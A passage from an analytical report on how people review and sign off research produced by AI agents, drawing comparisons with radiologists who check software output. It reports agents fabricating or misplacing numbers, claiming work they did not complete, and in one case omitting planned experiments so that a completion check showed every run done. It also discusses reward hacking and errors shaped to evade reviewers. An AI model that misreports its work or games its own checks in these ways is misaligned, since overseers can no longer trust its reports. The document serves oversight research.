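The previous section gave one possible base rate for agent-run research. Shen and colleagues found that the code did not match the report in 28 of 96 repositories, or 29%. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 reports, 29 of them flawed, and catches 30% of the flawed ones without ever objecting to a sound one. (The 30% is illustrative. The next section covers actual catch rates.) On average, the reviewer stops 8.7 flawed reports and signs the other 20.3, along with all 71 sound ones. The review has lowered the error rate only from 29% of all reports to about 22% of signed ones.

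Now suppose the agents improve until only 1 report in 100 is flawed, while the reviewer still catches the same share of flawed reports. For every 100 reports, the reviewer stops an average of 0.3 flawed ones and signs 0.7, so about 0.7% of the signed reports are flawed.

In general, if b is the base rate of error, s is the reviewer's sensitivity and c is the reviewer's specificity:

share of signed reports that are flawed = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c]

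When the reviewer raises no false alarms, c is 1 and the denominator simplifies to 1 − bs.

| Per 100 reports | 29 flawed | 1 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports the reviewer stops | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Flawed reports the reviewer signs | 20.3 | 0.7 |
| Flawed share of signed reports | 22% | 0.7% |
| Reports read for each flaw caught | 11 or 12 | 333 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, so the improvement in signed work comes entirely from the agents. Better reviewing alone would bring the first column down to 1% only if the reviewer caught about 97.5% of the flaws.

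If the reviewer also objects to 10% of sound reports, only about 3% of the objections in the second column are justified. A reviewer with that record will have trouble getting anyone to act on an objection, even a correct one.

The base rate can also show that a signer approves too much. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees medical AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would speak to any radiologist who accepted the software's result 99 times in 100 when it was right only 95 times. At least four of those acceptances must be mistakes. A research signer who approves 91 of 100 reports when 29 are flawed must have approved at least 20 flawed ones. This check can't show that a signer chose well, since one who approves exactly 71 reports may still have approved some flawed ones. It also requires knowing the base rate.

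### What rarity does to expert readers

The formula treats sensitivity as a fixed property of the reviewer, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. They first saw it in tasks where people watched for a signal that came and went, so a lapse of attention could explain a miss. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* summarises work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who also found the effect in visual searches, even when the picture stays on the screen for as long as the viewer wants. Viewers who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target, so they usually raise fewer false alarms as well.

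In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms under fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% of exams to about 1%. Each added case went to one of fourteen radiologists, none of whom reported recognising that a case did not belong. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in the laboratory, in a session of about three hours where half the cases had cancer.

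| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Trained readers could see most of the missed cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

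The two readings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, this should have made them less careful, which would have made the effect look smaller. They also explain why nobody can run a cleaner version. Radiologists would notice at once if half their patients in the clinic had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of cases would require them to read thousands of normal exams. The experiment is good evidence that rarity increases misses, but the 15 cancers missed in the clinic are too few to establish by how much.

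Some evidence is contrary. In a laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases across all possible thresholds for reporting disease. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. The two results are compatible if readers distinguish cases equally well when disease is rare but demand stronger evidence before reporting it. Cancers would still go unreported, but the problem may be easier to fix, because readers can lower their threshold if more false alarms are acceptable.

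One proposed remedy is to add known cancers to the workload so that cancers seem less rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared this with Australia's double reading. In their first laboratory experiment, the added cases changed how readily people reported a tumour, but neither it nor a second experiment with more realistic images gave convincing evidence that people became better at telling tumours from normal tissue.

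### Error rates in agent-written research

The error rate that a research signer faces depends on the agents and on what counts as an error. Older systems often reported experiments that had not happened as described. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) turned eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, into task descriptions and gave them to six automated research systems. Most of these systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now about two years old. They produced 45 manuscripts, of which 37 were long enough to review, and an automated review process accepted 10. Human experts then reviewed each accepted paper three times, and in 59% of these reviews they reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious.

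*FABSCORE*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, reports a larger count. Their tool extracts the numerical results and figure labels from a paper, and a coding agent then inspects the code, reruns experiments where necessary and gives a verdict on each claim. They use "fabrication" for any conflict between the paper and the code or its results, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Of 6,978 claims in 144 papers, the tool judged 21.2% fabricated, verified half and could not settle the rest. Most of the fabrications concerned the experimental procedure, and the most common cause was code that used simulated or typed-in values in place of part of the experiment.

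The papers came from systems of different ages:

- **AI Scientist (2024, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):** 43% of papers contained at least one fabrication.
- **MLR-Agent (2025, models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet):** 50%.
- **Agents4Science (a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, models not given):** 59% of accepted papers and 81.5% of rejected ones.
- **FARS (2026, models not given):** 10%.

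Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the tool reported in a sample of 30 papers. Nobody searched those papers for fabrications it had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

More recent agents have mostly been caught misdescribing work they did carry out. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents then each attempted all 15 problems, with the original code and data and no time limit. In results from October 2026, 114 of the 135 papers they wrote failed an integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, passed on none. No paper met all the scientists' conditions.

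The most common faults were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the agent's own records (85) and claims of work the agent had not completed (68). Only two papers presented typed-in numbers as computed results. In one run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then based its completion check on that program's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

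In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had invented the unsupported numbers in these papers or misplaced them. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the experiment the paper described and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a baseline run's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Another reported an overhead of 1.57, which matched only a log entry for a step that had taken 1.57 seconds. The remaining six numbers had no source in the files, although an agent might have calculated some of them without saving the result.

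The sample deliberately included many numbers that looked well supported, so 53 of 211 is not an estimate of the base rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues corrected for this in their final set of eight papers and estimated that about 69% of the numbers were properly supported.

A signer who searches the files for a suspicious number will therefore usually find it, whether or not it is in the right place. In these samples, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A stricter checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported. But it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the others were fine too. A signer who treated every uncertified number as wrong would send back much sound work.

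### Numbers, claims and whole papers

A November 2026 audit found a much lower error rate. For *SCIENTIST CREW*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two people check five finished papers by hand. Their own system of 30 specialist agents, built on Anthropic's Claude models, had written two of the papers, and a single Claude Code agent had written the other three. Among 618 numbers, the auditors found one error, a p-value that the results did not reproduce. They also found one citation that only partly supported its sentence, but no faulty references.

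Most of the problems the auditors found were claims that went beyond the evidence. There were five among 179 claim sentences, not counting one on which the auditors disagreed. For example, an abstract said that label noise (wrong labels in the training data) lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only logistic regression, one kind of linear classifier. The agents wrote up existing experiments, using results that people had supplied or that came from a published paper, so they had fewer chances to go wrong than an agent that also designs and runs the study.

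Even so, each of the five papers contained at least one error. The error rate per number can be low while the rate per paper is high, because a paper contains many numbers and claims. Only 0.4% of the claims FARS made were fabricated, but it made about 45 claims per paper, and one paper in ten was affected. A signer approves whole reports, so the formula should use the error rate per report.

| Source | Agents | Share with a problem, by part | Share with a problem, by paper |
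|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Several systems, 2024 to 2026 | 21% of claims | 48% |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues, FARS only | One system, 2026 | 0.4% of claims | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine agents, 2026 | 20% of integrity criteria | 84% |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra only | One agent, 2026 | 2% of integrity criteria | 27% |
| Nguyen and Bagci | Claude agents, 2026 | 0.2% of numbers, 3% of claim sentences | 5 of 5 |

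The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to grade the papers, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, it passed 12, compared with 6 under the official judge. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best results, so favouritism does not obviously explain the ranking. The two judges imply failure rates of 60% and 80% for the same papers, so a research group that wants to know its base rate has to decide how serious a discrepancy must be to count as a failure.

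### The newest models

The best current models fall short of what an employer would accept. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a set of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

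These scores are not error rates. Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A report with those weaknesses may contain no false statements, but a signer could still refuse it because it was not good enough.

In the most favourable account, Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output that they had checked by September 2026. Some of that work came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the integrity check on 9 of its 15 papers in the October benchmark. The two findings are compatible because the agents worked on theory, where machines can check proofs, and because a paper can fail an integrity check over a missing run or a misplaced number without containing a major scientific error.

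Finding no major errors in a partial check is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the two researchers had checked 10 of their 53 papers and experimental programmes, and would have recognised any major error, they would still have had a 5% chance of finding none when 26% of the output contained one. Finding none in all 53 would rule out rates above about 5.5% with 95% confidence. If they caught only 30% of major errors, it would rule out only rates above about 18%.

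### When errors are common

By the stricter counts, a signer should still expect to send many reports back. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 27% is close to the 29% in the worked example, and the other agents in that benchmark did worse. At these rates, sign-off largely consists of getting faulty reports fixed, so rejecting a report has to be easy. If every rejection delays a project and starts an argument, signers will have a reason to let doubtful reports through. In mammography, the routine way to object is to recall the woman for more images. Everyone expects most recalls to end without a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist does not have to be certain before requesting a recall.

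With research agents, rejecting an output can take even less effort. When a check fails in Nguyen and Bagci's system, the responsible agent receives the reason and gets up to two more attempts. Over five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors, which the agents fixed at the same stage of the work. The checks also raised eight false alarms, which required little more than a few corrections to the checking code.

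Sending work back without a specific objection seems to help much less. Lee and colleagues restarted each agent up to five times and asked it to assess its own work, yet 114 papers still failed. They read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. A signer who only asks an agent to look again is relying on the same lenient checking.

Reading individual reports stops making sense when every report is flawed, because b is then 1 in the formula and every signed report is flawed, however many the reviewer has stopped. Every report from six of the nine agents was flawed in the October benchmark. In that situation, a research group should refuse the whole batch and fix the agents. It can't use run length to pick out the risky reports. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that papers from longer runs failed more often because the weaker agents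 ran for longer. Among papers by the same agent, run length made no clear difference.

### When errors are rare

As agents improve, sign-off becomes a search for rare errors, which makes radiology a closer comparison. But radiologists' attention seems to be weakest in this kind of search. Reliable software may make this worse, because people tend to become less vigilant after working with it for a long time.

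Better agents would still make signed work more reliable, despite the prevalence effect. Suppose a research reviewer behaved like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, catching 88% of flaws when flaws are common and 70% when they are rare. If 29% of reports were flawed, 4.7% of the signed ones would be flawed. If 1% were flawed, the figure would fall to 0.3%. It would fall further, to 0.12%, if the reviewer still caught 88% of flaws, so the lower catch rate leaves two and a half times as many flawed reports among those signed. The danger is that people will credit the signature with the overall improvement when the reviewer is contributing less than before.

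Nobody has shown that the effect carries over to research review in this form. A radiologist scans an image for a suspicious shape, usually within minutes, while a research reviewer may spend days comparing a report with code and logs. Some of that work follows a checklist, which gives the reviewer less freedom to stop early. Other parts, such as deciding whether an odd result deserves a closer look, depend on the same willingness to raise an alarm, which falls when targets are rare.

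Research signers would also get less practice than the percentages suggest, because they would review far fewer cases than radiologists do. If 0.5% of exams show cancer, a radiologist who reads 2,000 exams a year sees about ten cancers. If 1% of reports are flawed, a researcher who reviews 50 reports a year sees one flawed report every two years. At a sensitivity of 30%, the researcher would catch one every six or seven years, which is longer than most AI models stay in use.

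The cost per catch rises too. Gusev and Bernal Neira allowed three working days to review each paper. At that rate, the reviewer in the worked example spends about 34 working days for each flaw caught when 29% of reports are flawed, and 1,000 working days, or about four years, when 1% are. In general, ignoring false alarms, a review is worth its cost only if:

harm prevented by catching one flaw > cost of one review / (b × s)

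It could be reasonable to spend four years of a researcher's time to stop a faulty training method before a developer applies it to a widely used model. Spending that long to catch a minor error in an internal note would be far too much. A group can justify reviewing every report when errors are common, but it has to decide which reports are important enough to review when errors are rare.

Reviewers also need to know where the rare errors are. Kottler told Knowable Magazine that an average accuracy of 95% doesn't tell a radiologist enough. The radiologist needs to know, for example, that a particular tool is wrong on 30% of scans when the patient moved. Research groups can collect similar information about their agents. In the October benchmark, the official judge failed 52% of the criteria that compared code with paper but only 1% of those that looked for typed-in results. A signer with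 limited time should start by checking the code against the paper. A group that knows the conditions under which its agents tend to fail can also have the reports produced under those conditions reviewed separately. Errors would be more common in those reports, so reviewers would have more reason to keep looking.

Planted errors can show whether signers are still looking. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely add known cases to the workload to measure how many cancers each radiologist misses. The Australian comparison suggests that such cases do not sharpen attention, but they would still give a figure for sensitivity, which ordinary work cannot. A research group could do the same with reports that contain a known flaw, but time is again the difficulty. Fifty mammograms take a radiologist an hour or two, while 50 planted reports at three days each would take a reviewer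 150 working days.

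## What the signer can check before signing

A radiologist can get through fifty mammograms in an hour or two because everything needed to judge each one is on the screen. The software worked from the same images. The radiologist can ignore its marks, read the images independently in a minute or two, and call the woman back for more if they are unclear.

The signer of a research study usually starts from a report that the agent wrote. It describes code, logs and data that the signer may never open, and repeating the work may take days. A radiologist in the same position would have to decide whether to believe the software's written findings without seeing the mammogram.

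A signer who sees the evidence may still not judge it independently. Software can sway what radiologists see in an image even when they look at it themselves.

### Readers with computer prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of using one's own judgement. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an early test with software far more primitive than today's. The researchers showed 20 readers from British screening centres 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, along with printouts of any abnormalities the software had marked. They chose the cases so that the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. All the readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed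 about a third of cancers, and the researchers tried to keep them from noticing that it was now doing much worse.

Readers who saw the software's marks found only 52% of the cancers. According to Mousa, 19 other readers who saw the same cases without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had not marked, and Mousa suggests that many readers took the absence of marks as a sign that the breast was healthy. This happened even though they had been told to look at the films in the usual way before turning to the marks.

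The experiment was not randomized, because the researchers added the second group, who read without marks, only after seeing the first group's results. Only 6 of the 19 readers in the second group were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 in the first, though that difference more likely hurt the second group than helped it. The researchers also deliberately used unusual cases, so the experiment shows what can happen when the software fails, but not whether using it does more harm than good overall.

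The earlier trial is better evidence on that, and it had 50 readers and 180 cases. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues report no significant difference between reading with and without prompts. But AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a later analysis of the same data, which found that prompts helped or did harm depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. Mousa also cites a 2011 review in which clinicians who received incorrect guidance from a computer were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians who had no computer guidance.

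Newer software can draft the whole report. In November 2026, Aidoc released results for its drafting software, First Read, which is still investigational. Specialist radiologists graded more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had started as software drafts. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), they found discrepancies that were probably important for the patient in 2.4% of CT reports written with the software and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

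These results are preliminary and come from the software's maker, and the graders judged the reports without following up the patients. Still, they suggest that a good draft can improve the signed report on average, much as AI assistance did in the prostate MRI study from the first section. They don't show how often radiologists corrected a wrong draft, which is the figure that matters most for sign-off.

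### Double reading and computer aids

Medicare began paying extra for the use of the early software in 2001, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms, Mousa reports. But a study of 43 clinics found that the seven that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

Double reading had a better record than software. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* pools ten studies that added software to a single reader and seventeen that added a second reader. A second reader raised both the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. In *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, Taylor and Potts (2008) found that software increased recalls, and that double reading reduced them only when disagreements went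 to arbitration. They concluded that screening programmes had strong grounds to prefer two readers with arbitration. But a large trial published the same year found that one reader with software matched two readers, as Yee (2008) reported in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*. This evidence is mixed, and all of it comes from an earlier generation of software.

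Double reading has one advantage over reading with software prompts, however good the software is. The second reader works from the image without seeing the first reader's conclusion, so the two readers form separate opinions before anyone compares them. A reader with prompts forms only one opinion, which the prompts may already have influenced. The breast-screening programme from the first section avoided this by using software to check the images only after two radiologists had decided not to recall the woman.

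A research signer could follow the same order by examining the results and writing down a view of them before reading the agent's conclusions. The signer would need the results in a form that a person can examine.

### Reviewers with a paper and its code

Peer review is the closest thing to sign-off in ordinary research, and it usually starts from a finished manuscript. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. The 30% catch rate in the previous section's examples is therefore realistic for a human reviewer, at least for errors like those in the trials.

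The results could be worse for agent-run research. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that records every step and includes an "audit agent" that can search the record and answer questions about it. The researchers took a paper based on one of the system's runs, an attempt to predict how mutations affect proteins, and had a language model alter it in 36 places so that it misrepresented the code or the logs. They had already discarded alterations that were easy to spot or that reviewers would almost certainly miss in the time allowed.

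Eight reviewers then had an hour each to find errors. Four, chosen at random, had only the paper and the code. They could search the code by keyword but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the research trace and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported, average per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found, average per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
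| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

In the group with only the paper and code, one reviewer found one planted error and the other three found none. Each group had only four people, so one unusually good or bad reviewer could change the averages a great deal. The fourteenfold difference is therefore a very rough estimate.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the AI used to search it, because the second group had both. Some alterations may have contradicted only the logs, which the first group did not have. The reported problems that matched no planted error are hard to interpret, since some may have been the research agent's own mistakes.

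Even the reviewers with the audit agent missed about 90% of the planted errors. At 3.5 errors an hour, finding all 36 would take more than ten hours, even if the later ones were no harder to find. A signer doesn't need to find every error, because a single serious one is enough to send a report back. But three of the four reviewers with only the paper and code found none of the planted errors.

### The same audit with and without the trace

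Queen and colleagues also ran an experiment without human reviewers, which gives a cleaner test of what the trace adds. They took 50 claims from their system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The model GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

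They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were actually altered with the share of altered claims that the model caught. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.965 with the research trace and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims as misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so without the trace the model must have missed most of the altered claims. If every claim it flagged was altered, it caught only about 15% of the altered claims.

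Half the claims in this test were wrong, a much higher rate than a signer should expect from good agents. The test also created these errors by altering the report, so it measures whether a model can tell when a report misdescribes the research, not whether it can tell if the research was sound.

A trace can also expose unsound research. In another of the system's projects, on genes in immune cells, an audit agent found that the research agent had identified paralogs, which are related genes that arose by duplication, by the first letters of their names. Every gene whose name began with "CD" therefore counted as a relative of the others. This undermined that round's conclusion. Someone who saw only the word "paralogs" in a report would have had no reason to question it.

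Having the files is not always enough, because the evidence can be hard to find in them. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on the files of two other research systems, and the auditing model did less well. One altered claim gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of the true 44.3%. The model caught this in only three of six audits, because the data summary pointed to another file for the correct number. Another alteration removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, and the auditing model missed this in all three audits.

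### Items that should have been there

A deleted warning is hard to notice because the remaining text can still be consistent without it. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose a study contract to address this problem. The contract is approved before the work starts and records what the study will do, what evidence it must produce and how much it may claim.

They prepared eight small study packages and made a faulty copy of each. They then showed every package separately, without the contract, to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked whether the package contained a defect.

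| Fault in the package | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Set-up differs from the approved version | 18 |
| Methods compared on unequal terms | 17 |
| Broad claim supported only by internal evidence | 17 |
| Incomplete set of files for reconstructing the study | 17 |
| Work carried out differs from the work approved | 16 |
| Results file does not match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
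| No statement of how the data was divided | 2 |
| Required results file missing | 1 |

The models could detect the first six faults from contradictions within the package. For example, some packages still contained digital fingerprints of the approved and executed versions, which a model could compare. The last two faults were omissions.

No model declared a faulty package clean. When the models missed a fault, they usually abstained, and in a few cases they gave no usable answer. The models had been instructed to abstain if they lacked information and not to treat missing evidence as proof of a defect, which partly explains the low figures. But an abstention was only a weak sign of a fault, because the models also abstained in 63 of 144 judgements of sound packages.

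A simple program that was given the contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. But the program also had a rule written for each fault, and Waks and Glocker had made all the examples themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that programs review better than models.

Their main argument is logical and doesn't depend on the experiment. Suppose a package lacks a file. If the approved plan required the file, the study is incomplete. If the plan made it optional, the study may be fine. The package looks the same either way, so a reviewer who sees only the package can't tell the two cases apart, however intelligent the reviewer is.

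The same thing happens with missing experiments. If an agent plans 24 runs but reports only 20, those 20 can look like a complete, consistent study. If the other four failed because the method is unstable, the reported average is too favourable. Claude Fable 5's four missing experiments in the October benchmark are a real example.

Radiologists can usually tell what is missing from an exam without a special document. A screening mammogram normally has two views of each breast, so a missing view is obvious. Research studies differ too much for a signer to know what each one should contain unless someone has written it down.

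### A second model as the second reader

A research group short of reviewers may want to use a second model the way screening programmes use a second radiologist. This helps less if the two models miss the same flaws. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine model judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means that their errors were unrelated and 1 means that they erred on exactly the same items. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

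effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges and the measured correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/r, about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been correct on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

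The same correlation would make a second reviewer less useful. If two reviewers each miss a share m of flaws, the share that both miss is:

missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.391, they miss about 10%. The second reviewer then halves the number of missed flaws, whereas an independent one would have cut it by four fifths.

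Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend using another developer's model as the reviewer, and Fujimura's study did so. In Kohli's data, using a different developer's model made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

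Those models are now old, and classifying sentences is very different from reviewing research. Kohli cautions that the correlation could be different for tasks such as code review. Kohli also estimates that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That estimate is rough because it comes from drawing ten answers at random from the same 100 people whose majority defined the correct answer, which may make the human panels look better than they were.

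Two radiologists can share blind spots too. In the Swiss review of interval cancers, radiologists found nothing abnormal in most of the earlier mammograms, even in hindsight. A second reader would probably not have helped those women. But both radiologists see the image, whereas two models that read the same report both lack whatever it leaves out. A research group can probably gain more by giving the second model different evidence, such as the research trace and the ability to rerun the code, than by choosing a model from a different developer.

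### The review backlog

Gusev and Bernal Neira expect a review of the agents' output to take about 160 working days. The output includes 1,699 pages of drafts, and some of the results exist only as notes. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week.

The agents produced all this in a few weeks on one computer, with subscriptions that cost $800 a month. If it took them four weeks, keeping up would take about eight full-time reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira think the agents spent most of that time waiting for usage limits to reset, so a group with a larger budget could need many more reviewers.

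Other groups have had the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a research system called ScientistTwo that generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

When people did all the research themselves, they could not easily sign off on more work than they understood, because they had to understand it to produce it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that agents remove this limit. Radiologists never had it, since a technologist takes the images, but they can manage without it because reading an image is quick. Someone who signs off on automated research lacks the understanding that comes from doing the work and has no quick way to check it.

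### Giving the signer something to look at

A research group can put its signers in a position more like the radiologist's, but it has to prepare before the agents start work.

The research trace is the nearest equivalent of the image. It should include failed and abandoned runs and be recorded by software that the agents cannot alter. Waks and Glocker's method depends on this, because an agent that could rewrite its own logs could make them agree with any report. Auditors had trouble with some of the files in Queen and colleagues' tests, which suggests that each claim should also link directly to the run that supports it.

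Few signers will have time to read a full trace, so they will need something like an audit agent to search it. That brings back the risk of automation bias, because a signer may assume that nothing is wrong when the agent reports no problems, as the readers in 2004 seem to have done with unmarked mammograms. Audit agents can also raise false alarms. In Queen and colleagues' trial, one reviewer disputed an inconsistency the agent had reported by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the objection. A sensible precaution is for the signer to choose a few important claims, follow them through the trace and write down a conclusion before seeing the agent's list of problems.

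If the plan is fixed in advance, the signer knows what the trace should contain. The frozen mini-papers in the reward-hacking study already record the method and the data. Waks and Glocker would add a list of every expected run, the rules for judging the results, the evidence each claim requires and the broadest claim allowed. If the plan lists 24 runs, the report has to account for all 24, and a retry of a failed run does not count as a new run.

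Agents often need to change course during a study, so a plan that fixed every step would hinder them. Waks and Glocker suggest fixing the rules for making changes instead. The plan would specify which decisions the agents may take in response to results, when they may stop and which changes need fresh approval. Much of this is still a design, and their software enforces only a small part of it.

The signer also needs the means to rerun the work. In the reward-hacking study, training the model takes about half an hour, so a signer could repeat it the same day. Extending the mathematics test would be more useful, because it was too small for a 10-point drop to count as a failure. Using 800 problems instead of 200 would halve the statistical uncertainty, and the test would then reject drops larger than about 6 points, including a real loss of 10. Ordering this test would be much like a radiologist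 recalling a woman because the first images were unclear.

Changing an analysis can also reveal problems that an exact rerun would repeat. Queen and colleagues used a version of the audit agent that can run new analyses in a separate folder without changing the original files. They rechecked a finding that a certain class of immune-cell genes was rich in possible drug targets. The finding weakened once the new analysis accounted for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene, and only the link with small-molecule drugs remained.

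If repeating a large training run is too expensive, the signer can still rerun the tests on the saved model or repeat the training on a smaller scale. If neither is possible, the signer has to rely on the plan and the trace, and should state in the approval which results nobody has reproduced.

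## Errors shaped by what the reviewer fails to notice

A signer who has the research trace, a fixed plan and the means to rerun a study will still overlook some flaws. This matters more if the agents' errors are concentrated among the kinds the signer tends to miss than if they fall there only by chance. Errors are adversarial when they are shaped by what the reviewer fails to notice, whether the system intends them or training produced them. Radiologists seldom meet such errors in their software, so their record is a poor guide to how well human sign-off catches them.

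### Why imaging software does not adapt to the radiologist

Hospital detection software is usually a fixed model. Its maker trains and tests it before sale, and afterwards it marks the same image the same way whoever is on duty. It gets no reward when a radiologist overlooks one of its mistakes, so its mistakes cannot shift towards the kinds that radiologists overlook. The software can mark or score a mammogram, and some products can draft a report, but it cannot hide an image or choose which exam the radiologist reads next.

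The errors of radiology software depend on the images and the patients. Accuracy drops at hospitals that did not supply the training data, and Kottler gave the example of a tool that often fails when the patient moves during the scan. A radiologist can learn these conditions and check more carefully when they occur. That knowledge, and any measurement of how many software errors the radiologist catches, stays valid until the hospital's software, scanners or mix of patients changes.

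There are exceptions. Someone with access to the images can alter one so that the software misreads it while a person sees nothing odd. This is a security problem, because the adversary is an intruder. Software can also learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. If the sickest patients in the training data all went through one machine, traces of that machine in the image predict illness, and the software fails at hospitals where they don't. This resembles reward hacking, because training rewarded correct answers however the software reached them. But nothing in the training favoured cues that radiologists overlook, and the radiologist can still read the image.

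A milder problem comes from the labels. If a developer trains software on radiologists' own readings, a breast with a cancer that everyone missed is labelled healthy, and the software learns to miss similar cancers. Developers can limit this by using biopsy results and later diagnoses as labels.

### Mistakes, reward hacking and deception

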